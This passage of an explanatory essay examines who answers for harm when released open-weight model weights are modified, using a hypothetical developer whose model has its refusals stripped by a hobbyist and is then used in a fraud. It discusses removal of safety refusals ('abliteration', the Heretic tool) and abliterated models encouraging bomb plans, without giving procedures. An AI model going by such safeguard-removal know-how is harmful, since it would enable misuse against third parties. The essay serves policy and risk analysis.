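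The Commission can also order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. Once the weights are public, though, a large fine would probably have more effect, by changing the provider's next decision.

### The clause in California's vetoed bill

In August 2024, California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have made developers responsible for cheaply modified versions of their models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the following month. The bill would have applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million.

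Under the bill, anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. Versions made with less fine-tuning, unmodified copies, and copies changed in other ways would have been "covered model derivatives", and the original developer's duties would still have applied to them.

The original developer had to take reasonable care to prevent both its model and these derivatives from posing an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. The developer also had to explain in its safety plan how it tested for risks from later modification.

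SB 1047's minimum of 3 × 10²⁵ operations is 30% of the bill's main threshold, close to the EU's one third. Below that minimum, the bill expressly left the original developer responsible, whereas in the EU this can only be inferred.

The bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee against harm, although critics argued that no company could answer for what strangers did with its weights and that the clause would discourage open release. The duty to be able to shut a model down applied only to copies the developer controlled. A developer that had tested thoroughly and found little danger would have had a good defence, but publication would have been hard to justify if the developer knew the model became dangerous without refusals.

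In his veto message, Newsom objected mainly to the bill's focus on large, expensive models. He thought this focus could create a false sense of security, since smaller models might prove just as dangerous. So the veto wasn't a judgement against the derivative clause in particular.

### How newer state laws treat modified models

California's replacement, SB 53, has applied since January 2026 and has no such clause. It keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations and counts the developer's later fine-tuning towards it. A person becomes a frontier developer only by using or intending to use that much computation, so someone who edits a finished model doesn't qualify, however powerful the model is.

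SB 53 applies to publishing a model's weights, because its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify. The developer must publish a report on the model before or at release. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also explain how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law does not expressly require that explanation to cover removed safeguards, but an assessor can check whether it does.

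The law's incident-reporting rules fit open-weight models awkwardly. One reportable incident is unauthorised modification of a model's weights that leads to death or injury, but if Tom's licence allowed him to edit the weights, his modification was authorised. A death could still be reportable under another heading if it resulted from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines using thresholds of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

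New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. The version legislators passed in June 2025 required large developers to describe how they tested whether modifying a model could increase the risk of critical harm. It also covered some models made by distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Legislators later amended the act to bring it closer to SB 53, so a releaser should check the final text before relying on either provision. Even the June 2025 version did not treat a hobbyist with a cheap editing tool as a regulated developer.

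An assessor should ask the same questions about Illinois' SB 315: whose computation counts, whether publishing weights is deployment, and whether the developer must plan for later changes. Under SB 53, the first question is enough to show that Alder isn't covered, because its training took less than a hundredth of the law's threshold of 10²⁶ operations.

### Paying for harm

Liability law can apply to companies that fall below all these thresholds. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person has to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. Bare weights are less certain to count as a product, because the directive excludes pure information such as source code.

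Free and open-source software is exempt if its maker develops or supplies it outside a commercial activity. That probably protects Tom. Corvid is a company and may be publishing Alder to attract paying customers, so the exemption may not cover it even though the download is free. A business that builds an exempt model into a commercial product can be liable for defects in it.

The directive also treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it, as its manufacturer. Where product-safety rules set no other threshold, a change is substantial if it alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or increases the risk.

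Under the first condition, if Corvid's risk assessment predicts that people will remove Alder's refusals, a claimant could argue that Tom's edit wasn't substantial and that Corvid is still the manufacturer. But Corvid would gain little by leaving the prediction out, because courts must consider a product's reasonably foreseeable use when they decide whether it is defective, and researchers have publicly described the removal of refusals since 2023.

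Corvid could reply that Alder had no defect when it was published, because Tom created the danger. The claimant would answer that Alder's refusals were easy to remove from the start. No settled rule determines which argument would win. Many likely victims could not claim under the directive, because it covers injury, damaged property and lost data but not money lost to a scam.

In the United States, an injured person could sue a releaser for negligence, and would generally have to show that the releaser failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. Under a widely cited principle in the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, a summary of American case law, defendants can remain liable for harm from another person's crime if the likelihood of that crime is what made their conduct careless.

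Courts sometimes compare the cost of a precaution, *B*, with the probability of harm, *P*, multiplied by the size of the loss, *L*. Failing to take the precaution suggests negligence if

*B* < *PL*

where *P* is strictly the probability that the precaution would remove. Corvid's earlier example put the chance of serious harm at 1.96%. If the loss would be $100 million, a precaution that halved the chance would save $980,000 on average. A court using this formula would expect Corvid to take it if it cost $500,000, but not if it cost $2 million.

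Causation is the harder problem for a claimant. If the criminal could have downloaded an equally capable model from another developer, Corvid can argue that the harm would have happened anyway. That argument is weaker if Corvid's model is clearly more capable than other open-weight models. Licence terms that disclaim liability give Corvid little protection against a victim's claim, since the victim probably never agreed to them.

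Courts have little experience with claims about models that third parties have modified. Records of careful testing would help Corvid show that it took reasonable care, but they would help the claimant if they showed that Corvid found a serious danger and released the model anyway.

### Offences aimed at abusive image models

Lawmakers have dealt more directly with image models that people adapt to make child sexual abuse material. In its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, the UK government proposed a specific offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for creating such material, with a maximum sentence of five years in prison.

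In early 2025, Williams and colleagues described the offence as still part of a bill. Anyone relying on it now needs to check the final wording and whether the government has brought it into force, because a UK act can become law before its offences take effect.

The offence depends on what someone made or adapted the model to do, not on how much computation they used. A person who trains a small adapter on abuse images would commit it, and so could a redistributor who supplies the adapter. The company that published the general-purpose image model the adapter modifies would not normally commit it. The same approach would work less well for language models, because a model without refusals has many lawful uses and its maker may have no particular crime in mind.

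From 2 December 2026, the EU also bans AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or non-consensual sexually explicit content, as Help Net Security reports. Anyone releasing an image model's weights should get legal advice on how far the ban extends, because the AI Act distinguishes a model from the system built around it.

### Three ways to regulate modification

Williams and colleagues, who focus on the EU and the UK, describe three broad options for closing these gaps: policymakers can regulate modifiers directly, require the original developers to reduce the risks of modification, or rely on voluntary guidance and existing liability law.

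Regulators could require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report incidents. The main advantage of regulating modifiers directly is that they know what they changed, and the original developer can't predict every change. Regulators could also step in when the original safeguards fail. But modifiers are numerous, live all over the world and range from individuals to large corporations. Many lack the information about the original model they would need to assess it, and compliance would burden small developers most.

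Williams and colleagues suggest limiting such rules to modifiers who are likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. The EU's experience shows how hard it is to identify them, since a test based on computation would cover a company that extensively retrains a harmless model but miss Tom. A rule against deliberately removing safeguards from highly capable models would target them better, though anonymous uploaders could ignore it. It might still help, because a few accounts make a large share of the original safety-removed models.

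The second option places the duty on developers, who are fewer, richer and easier to find. A regulator could require them to build in safeguards and limit certain modifications. The objections are that developers can't anticipate everything, may restrict too much to protect themselves, and may leave the regulator powerless if their safeguards fail.

For open-weight models, this option applies mostly to the decision to publish, because the developer can't screen later changes. Corvid can already test its models, filter data and release in stages. A rule that required more than this would effectively ban publishing some models.

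Relying on guidance and liability law would keep regulation narrow and spare harmless modifiers new paperwork. Guidance could help someone like Siân, who wants to preserve Alder's refusals and may only need to know that she should test them again after fine-tuning. It would do little to stop someone who removes refusals on purpose. Liability normally applies only after somebody is harmed, and it does little for the victim if they can't identify the modifier or the modifier has no money.

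Williams and colleagues recommend that governments combine the options: issue guidance for both original developers and modifiers, include modification risks in any rules for original developers, and monitor modifiers in case they too need targeted rules. They expect rules for original developers to be necessary, and the ease of removing refusals supports that view. Waiting to see whether modifiers need rules is riskier for open-weight models than for hosted ones, because published weights can't be recalled.

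## Deciding what the releaser is answerable for

The law gives Corvid few duties to plan for people like Tom, but that doesn't settle whether Corvid is morally responsible for what follows. Suppose Dean, whom nobody in the chain has met, downloads Ines's compressed copy of Tom's model and uses it to write messages for a scam that empties several pensioners' savings accounts. Dean is clearly to blame. Corvid may also be answerable, meaning it owes people an explanation of its part in the harm and deserves blame if that explanation is poor.

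### Four grounds of responsibility

People usually hold someone responsible for a harm if that person helped cause it, could have foreseen it, had some control over it, and had a reasonable alternative.

Corvid helped cause the scam, since Ines's copy wouldn't exist if Corvid had kept Alder's weights private. But the company that made Dean's laptop also helped cause it, and Dean might have found another model. Corvid's causal role is a reason to examine its conduct, but does little to show that Corvid is answerable for the scam.

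Corvid could not have foreseen Dean himself, but it only needed to foresee the kind of thing he did. It estimated that someone would almost certainly remove Alder's refusals if the model became popular, and that the chance of serious harm after that was about 2%. Corvid therefore has to explain why it accepted that risk. Whether anyone like Dean turns up doesn't affect how good the explanation is, because later events don't change what Corvid knew when it decided.

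Corvid had full control over the weights until it chose to publish them, and almost none afterwards. It couldn't have stopped Tom on the day he edited the model, but it can still be answerable for choosing to give up that control, just as people blame a drunk driver for getting into the car even if he could no longer brake in time.

Whether Corvid had a reasonable alternative depends on how much harm the alternative would have prevented and what would have been given up for it. Keeping Alder private would have deprived Siân's hospital of a useful model, and Dean could probably have run his scam with a different one. Corvid would have much less of an excuse if it had skipped an easy precaution that would have made the harm less likely.

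### The case for holding the releaser responsible

The argument against Corvid combines three facts about open release: people will predictably remove the refusals, nobody can recall the weights, and only the releaser can prevent all the later decisions at once. Releasers also gain from publishing. Bengio and colleagues observed in January 2025 that companies releasing open-weight models often see their software frameworks become industry standards, as was happening with Meta's Llama. Corvid owes strangers a better explanation than a hobbyist with nothing to gain would, if it gets the customers while they bear the risk.

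Corvid could have prevented everything that followed by not releasing the model, but that would have prevented Siân's work too. Its power to prevent is therefore a weaker ground for holding it answerable than it looks. That power gives Corvid a strong reason to decide carefully, since nobody can correct the decision later, but it doesn't show that Corvid should have decided against release.

### The case against

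The releaser's main defence is that Tom and Dean are adults who freely chose what to do. Many people think that someone who acts knowingly and voluntarily takes over responsibility from whoever made the act possible. Without some such principle, anyone who published a chemistry textbook would risk being blamed for its misuse.

The principle has limits. A shopkeeper who sells a kitchen knife isn't to blame for a stabbing, unless the customer had just threatened to stab somebody. Corvid falls between these cases because it knows that a few of its thousands of users will misuse Alder, but not which ones. Pharmacies, which have the same problem, sell aspirin to nearly anyone but keep morphine locked away, even though most people who want morphine are in pain. Dean is responsible for the fraud because he chose freely, but Corvid still has to match its precautions to the danger of what it releases.

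A related defence is that a language model is a general tool. Weidmann, who made Heretic, told NPR that AI is an information processing and retrieval system, much like a search engine, and that criminals use it because it is a tool. This defence works well for a model that does thousands of ordinary things and is no better at crime than the alternatives, but less well for one with an unusually dangerous use. The comparison with a search engine is also imperfect because a model can encourage its user. Samuel Hunter of NCITE said some abliterated models respond to a bomb plan with cheerful encouragement, which worried him more than the information they gave.

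Weidmann also argues that if only the powerful have unrestricted models, they will "lock in power structures forever", and he is working to keep Heretic available even if platforms delete the models people make with it. He is claiming that the good effects of unrestricted models outweigh the bad, which could be true even if Corvid were partly responsible for the bad ones.

Corvid could also point out that Dean had plenty of other models to choose from. To judge that defence, an assessor has to work out how much Alder added to the existing danger.

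### Measuring what a release adds

Kapoor and colleagues call this added danger "marginal risk", meaning the risk from open models beyond what closed models and older technologies pose. They proposed six steps for assessing it, one threat at a time, and worked through two examples in February 2024.

| Step | Finding software flaws automatically | Sexual deepfakes of real people |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Name the threat and who is behind it | Hackers, from individuals to states, search for flaws to exploit | Individuals and online groups alter pictures of public figures or people they know |
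| 2. Describe the risk without open models | Attackers already have automated search tools | People already use Photoshop and face-swapping; one Telegram bot made over 100,000 sexualised images of women |
| 3. Describe existing defences | Layered security, rewards for reporting flaws, defenders using the same tools | Social media platforms remove images, and a non-profit coordinates removals |
| 4. Look for evidence of added risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Modifiers can train a model to depict one person, and non-experts can then use it |
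| 5. Ask how easily society could defend itself | Fairly easily, because the models also help defenders | With difficulty, because the models run on a phone or laptop |
| 6. State the assumptions | Defenders keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them | People will go on misusing models that are already public |

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open release to be low for finding software flaws and considerable for deepfakes. They also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found the analysis incomplete in six, which helps explain why researchers had disagreed so much.

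The result for software flaws is out of date because AISI has since found open-weight models only a few months behind closed ones at hacking. An assessor would have to repeat at least the fourth and fifth steps. Tse and colleagues add that most evaluations still don't compare models systematically with existing tools, although that comparison is the method's purpose.

The framework favours Corvid in the case of Dean's scam, because fraudsters could already write convincing messages by hand or with other models, and spam filters catch many such messages whoever wrote them. But Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework isn't a complete method for deciding whether to release a model. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits, or account for unforeseen dangers or what is lost by withholding a model.

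### If everyone points to everyone else

In the earlier example, five developers each improved only slightly on the previous model, while the combined danger kept growing. If every releaser defends itself by pointing to the models already available, nobody answers for the combined danger.

A LessWrong post, *marginal risk is bs*, compares this defence to one a careless virus laboratory might offer. If the lab has a 1% chance each month of starting a pandemic, the post argues, the existence of other careless labs doesn't make that acceptable. Commenters discuss an example with three developers who are each independently 80% likely to cause a disaster. The chance of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%. Without one of the developers, it would be 1 − 0.2², or 96%, so each developer can claim to add only 3.2 percentage points. Those claims total 9.6 points, so nobody has accepted responsibility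 for almost 90 points of the risk.

Some companies have written this reasoning into their policies. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a paper from the research organisation GovAI, found safety frameworks that allow a company to weaken its safeguards if a competitor has released a similar model with weaker ones. GovAI considers marginal risk a sensible measure in general, but objects to using competitors' latest models as the baseline.

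Comparing a new product with existing ones can work in other industries. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, cite a European transport principle under which a new system must be at least as safe as the current state of the art. But a new train usually replaces an old one, whereas a new open-weight model adds to those already available. Ziosi and colleagues also describe fixed limits. Under an American aviation standard, for example, a failure that prevents safe flight and landing should occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, regardless of how safe other aircraft are.

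An assessor could instead use a fixed baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline set before modern AI, such as 2023 technology, from one set by the most dangerous models now available. Its review of developers' policies found them inconsistent about which baseline they used. Bengio and colleagues recommend setting a stable limit on tolerable risk before measuring marginal risk. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is particularly critical of comparing each open-weight release with the last, because a developer who finds the total risk too high can withdraw a closed model but not an open one.

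Under these proposals, Corvid can still say that Alder added little to the risk of fraud, but it also has to say at what level of total risk it would have refused to add any more.

### Whom withholding delays

Marginal risk also depends on who lacks access to a similar model. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares how a release affects three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can steal a model, train a copy on its outputs or buy access through a middleman. Opportunistic attackers use whatever is easily available. Defenders, such as the people who maintain widely used software, often have fewer ways round a restriction than sophisticated adversaries do.

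Commey assumes that if a developer withholds a model, each sophisticated adversary and each defender eventually gets an adequate substitute after a random wait. The chance of getting one in any short period stays constant, at a rate *λ* per year, so the chance of still having none after *t* years is e^(−*λt*). Publishing the weights gives everyone the model immediately. The expected capability that publication adds for a group, measured at time *t*, is therefore

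*q* e^(−*λt*)

where *q* is how useful the model is to that group. With Commey's illustrative rates of 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders, the average waits are 1.05 and 1.43 years. After one year, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute and a defender a 50% chance. If the model is equally useful to both, publishing it adds more for the defender.

The main result concerns the whole period of restriction. Commey gives later years less weight, using a discount rate *ρ*, and shows that a group's expected time with the capability is

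*λ* / [*ρ*(*λ* + *ρ*)]

With *ρ* at 0.35, this comes to 2.09 discounted years for adversaries and 1.90 for defenders. Withholding a model therefore favors sophisticated adversaries over defenders whenever the adversaries find substitutes faster.

That doesn't prove that publishing is better. Opportunistic attackers have few other routes to the model, so a release gives them almost all of its usefulness, and nobody can undo lasting losses. Commey includes these effects in a larger calculation of social welfare under four policies, run first with one set of baseline assumptions and then with 2,048 combinations of values.

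| Policy | Welfare at baseline | Share of combinations where it did best |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted or otherwise controlled access | −1.459 | 18.3% |
| Selected defenders first, public release later | −1.067 | 31.3% |
| Open weights with ordinary safeguards | −1.112 | 43.6% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.955 | 6.8% |

The last column depends on the ranges Commey chose, so it is not the probability that a policy is right. When he widened the ranges, controlled access did best in 32.3% of combinations, almost level with safeguarded open weights at 33.4%.

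Several changes can reverse the argument for release. If defenders find substitutes quickly (*λ* = 1.5) and adversaries slowly (*λ* = 0.2), publication adds 3.7 times as much capability for adversaries as for defenders after a year. Publication can also favour adversaries if the model is far more useful for attack than for defence. More opportunistic misuse also strengthens the case for controlled access, which did best in 2.5% of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and 38.2% in the highest quarter.

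The assumption that groups find substitutes independently is doubtful for open-weight models. If a competitor publishes a similar model, adversaries and defenders can both download it that day, so neither group waits longer than the other. Commey acknowledges that his model leaves out such shared events. He also lists six quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group waits and how many attackers only a public release would enable. Corvid can't use his numbers to decide what to do, but it could use the list to test its own claims about delay.

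He also found that safeguards an expert can remove may still be worth including if they deter enough casual misuse to make up for the legitimate work they obstruct. So Tom's ability to strip out the refusals is a poor excuse for publishing Alder without any.

### What the benefits can justify

The strongest reasons to publish weights are benefits that a hosted model can't fully provide. Kapoor and colleagues point out that researchers need the weights for several kinds of work on how models function and fail. Companies also regularly retire closed models, which prevents other scientists from repeating experiments on them. Some research needs a model without safety filters, such as simulating online behavior, including abuse. But tracing a model's bias to its source also requires the training data.

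Open weights let Siân adapt a model to Welsh without sending patients' notes to another company. Few hospitals could afford to train their own model. Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training the Llama 2 models would have cost about $6 million at early 2024 prices, and leading models now cost far more.

Open release also spreads power by letting users set their own limits on a model. Because users can adapt it in different ways, a single fault is less likely to affect every service built on it. Kapoor and colleagues expect open models to increase competition among the businesses that build on them, but not among the few companies that make the chips.

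In 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that the evidence didn't yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The agency recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor models and act as they improved. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) argues that restriction is also misdirected, because customers can fine-tune safety training out of some hosted models, although the host can still cut off a customer it catches.

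Corvid may properly cite Alder's benefits in its explanation, but the patients who gain from Alder are different people from the pensioners Dean robbed. Corvid should therefore be able to show that it couldn't have provided most of the benefit with less risk. If Siân's hospital had been the only serious user, Corvid could have given it a private copy. That is impractical when thousands of hospitals, schools and laboratories want one.

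### A limit that no benefit overrides

Some writers think weighing benefits is the wrong approach for the most dangerous models. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue that publishing weights that can help people make weapons of mass destruction may be a far greater threat than a rival superpower stealing those weights. A state that steals a model can keep it secret, but publication also gives it to terrorists, who are much more likely to create biological weapons. They propose an international agreement, based on the treaty that bans biological weapons, against publishing any model as capable as an expert virologist.

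Under an agreed limit, developers who exceeded it couldn't excuse themselves by pointing to each other's equally capable models. The limit would also bind the developer most inclined to publish, which an individual company's policy can't do.

Kapoor and colleagues were more sceptical about biological risk. They cited two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly increase people's access to the information needed for an attack, compared with the internet. They also suggested that information might not be the main obstacle. Those studies tested much weaker models than today's, so they are little help in deciding whether to publish a current one.

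It is also hard to tell when a model matches an expert virologist. OpenAI's fine-tuned gpt-oss beat the human scores on some biology tests and fell short on others, so the same model could be above or below the limit depending on the test. An agreement would have to name the tests, require developers to remove the model's refusals before testing, and state how close to the limit a result could come.

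Companies can also change the limits they set for themselves. *Silent Revision* (2026), a study of changes to developers' safety policies, describes a developer that had promised not to release a model if tests showed a "high" risk of catastrophe. A later version of the policy allowed release if the developer had shown that its safeguards reduced the risk to moderate or lower. The developer disclosed the change, and the new rule may be reasonable for a hosted model, but for open weights it would depend on safeguards that a modifier can remove.

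### Sharing responsibility among many hands

Dean's victims may find that almost everyone in the chain has an excuse. Corvid published a model that refused to help with fraud, Tom defrauded nobody, and Ines only compressed a file. *What's my role?* (2024), a paper on safety-critical AI, credits Thompson with introducing this as the problem of many hands, in which it is difficult even in principle to determine who is responsible for an outcome because many people contributed to it.

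Building AI systems from separate components makes the problem worse. According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Widder and Nafus interviewed engineers and found that working this way can lead people to answer only for the part they control. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (2025) describes the result as a "nobody's fault" environment, in which each company can plausibly blame another and poor records hide where the failure happened. Ines made the failure harder to trace when she left her model's parent field blank.

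Each person's responsibility shrinks to nothing only if people treat responsibility as a fixed total to be divided among everyone involved. If two inspectors both approve an unsafe bridge without looking at it, each has completely failed to inspect it. *What's my role?* proposes assigning responsibility by role, and the same approach can separate what each person in Alder's chain has to explain.

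| Person | What they could reasonably foresee | What they could have done instead | What they answer for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corvid | Someone would probably remove the refusals | Test a modified copy, reduce its dangers, delay or withhold the weights | Exposing the public to whatever Alder could do without refusals |
| Tom | Strangers would use his model for purposes he disliked | Remove fewer refusals or keep the copy private | Making and publishing a version that refused nothing |
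| Ines | More people would be able to run the model | Check what it was, label it or leave it alone | Spreading it further and obscuring its origin |
| Dean | His victims would lose their savings | Not commit fraud | The fraud itself |

Dean deserves by far the most blame because he intended the harm. Tom has a weaker defense than Corvid because he removed all of the model's refusals just to get answers about overdoses, and he knew exactly what he was publishing. Corvid still has just as much to explain about its own testing, though poor testing by Corvid would not excuse Tom.

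Siân is not in the table because nothing she added helped with the scam. She might belong there if Dean had used the model's medical knowledge to poison somebody. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) points out that a risk can come from how several parties' contributions interact, and suggests that anyone who created or increased it should be part of the analysis. Even then, Siân could explain that she published clinical knowledge for hospitals and meant to keep the refusals, but she would still have to explain why she hadn't tested them.

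Roles work better if people agree on them in advance. Kapoor and colleagues found no settled expectations about how the developer and users of an open model should divide responsibility for safety. They advise developers to publish the precautions they have taken and those they are leaving to others. If Alder's model card had included an instruction for modifiers to retest its refusals after fine-tuning, Siân would have known that retesting was her job.

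### Three releases

Alder is the easiest of the three cases. It is a small chat model, its worst-case test showed no serious new danger, and thousands of similar models without refusals are already available. Commey's assumption that opportunistic attackers have few alternatives is wrong here, because Dean could have downloaded any of those models. Publishing Alder therefore seems justified, provided Corvid actually did the test. A company that published the same model without checking might cause no more harm, but it would have no good explanation for taking the risk.

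Suppose Corvid plans to release an image model. Modifiers will predictably train versions of it to make sexual pictures of real people, a misuse that has been harming victims for years. The free-agent defence is strong against blaming Corvid for a particular picture, since whoever makes it chooses the victim. But because the misuse is predictable, Corvid should consider leaving sexual images out of the training data, and should test how easily a modifier could restore the ability. Kapoor and colleagues think that stopping image models from spreading is no longer feasible, but that acting against versions tailored to this abuse is feasible and warranted. Anyone who hosts a version trained on a named woman can see what it is for, and so has less excuse than Corvid. Corvid's position would be weaker if its model made more convincing pictures than existing ones, because Corvid could no longer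 say that the release added nothing to what modifiers could already do.

The third case is Rowan, a much larger Corvid model whose fine-tuned copy scores just below the level at which it could help a novice make a biological weapon. The positions differ on this case. A strict marginal-risk argument would allow Corvid to publish if an equally capable open-weight model exists. A fixed limit would also allow it, but only narrowly. Both the test and Corvid's attempt to imitate an attacker involve some error. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that some models might enable acute misuse if published, even with safeguards. Because many lives are at stake and the weights can't be recalled, Corvid should treat a result this close to the limit as a failure and keep Rowan private.

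Corvid might instead give Rowan to selected defenders before everyone else. Commey calculates the chance that they put protection in place before either adversaries find a substitute or the model is released publicly. If defenders deploy protection at a rate of 0.5 a year and adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 4 a year, a one-year head start gives defenders only an 11% chance. Even an unlimited head start would raise it only to 1 in 9, or 11.1%. Defenders may be able to patch software within weeks, but developing and distributing a vaccine usually takes much longer. A head start for biologists could therefore end before anyone is protected, so Corvid would need evidence of working defences before publishing.

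### What each position asks of a releaser

| Position | Before release | At release | After release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users answer for their own acts | Check that the model works as described | Publish it and describe it honestly | Leave misuse to the police and courts |
| Marginal risk | Compare each threat with existing tools and defences | Publish if the added risk is small, and state the assumptions | Repeat the comparison as models and defences change |
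| Commey's comparison of groups | Estimate how long each group would wait for a substitute and what a release would add | Choose between hosting, early access for defenders and open weights | Review the decision if a rival model appears, costs fall or promised defences don't arrive |
| Fixed limit | Choose the tests and the limit, then test a copy without refusals | Withhold any model over the limit, whatever competitors have done | Keep the limit in place for the next model |
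| Shared responsibility | Reduce the dangers that only the releaser can reduce | Publish the test results and the tasks left to modifiers and platforms | Monitor derivatives, act on reports and explain any failure |

Corvid can combine most of these views. It could set a fixed limit, assess marginal risk only for models below that limit, and then tell modifiers what it expects of them. The view that users alone are answerable is harder to combine with the others, because it gives Corvid no reason to find out what Alder can do without refusals.

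If Dean's victims ask Corvid for an explanation, it should be able to show them what it predicted, what it tested and why it published the model anyway. It can also report Ines's copy to the platform and tell other hosts how to recognise it. If the scam revealed an ability that Corvid's tests had missed, Corvid should say so publicly so that other developers can test for it. Corvid should also not publish a stronger model until its own tests can detect that ability.
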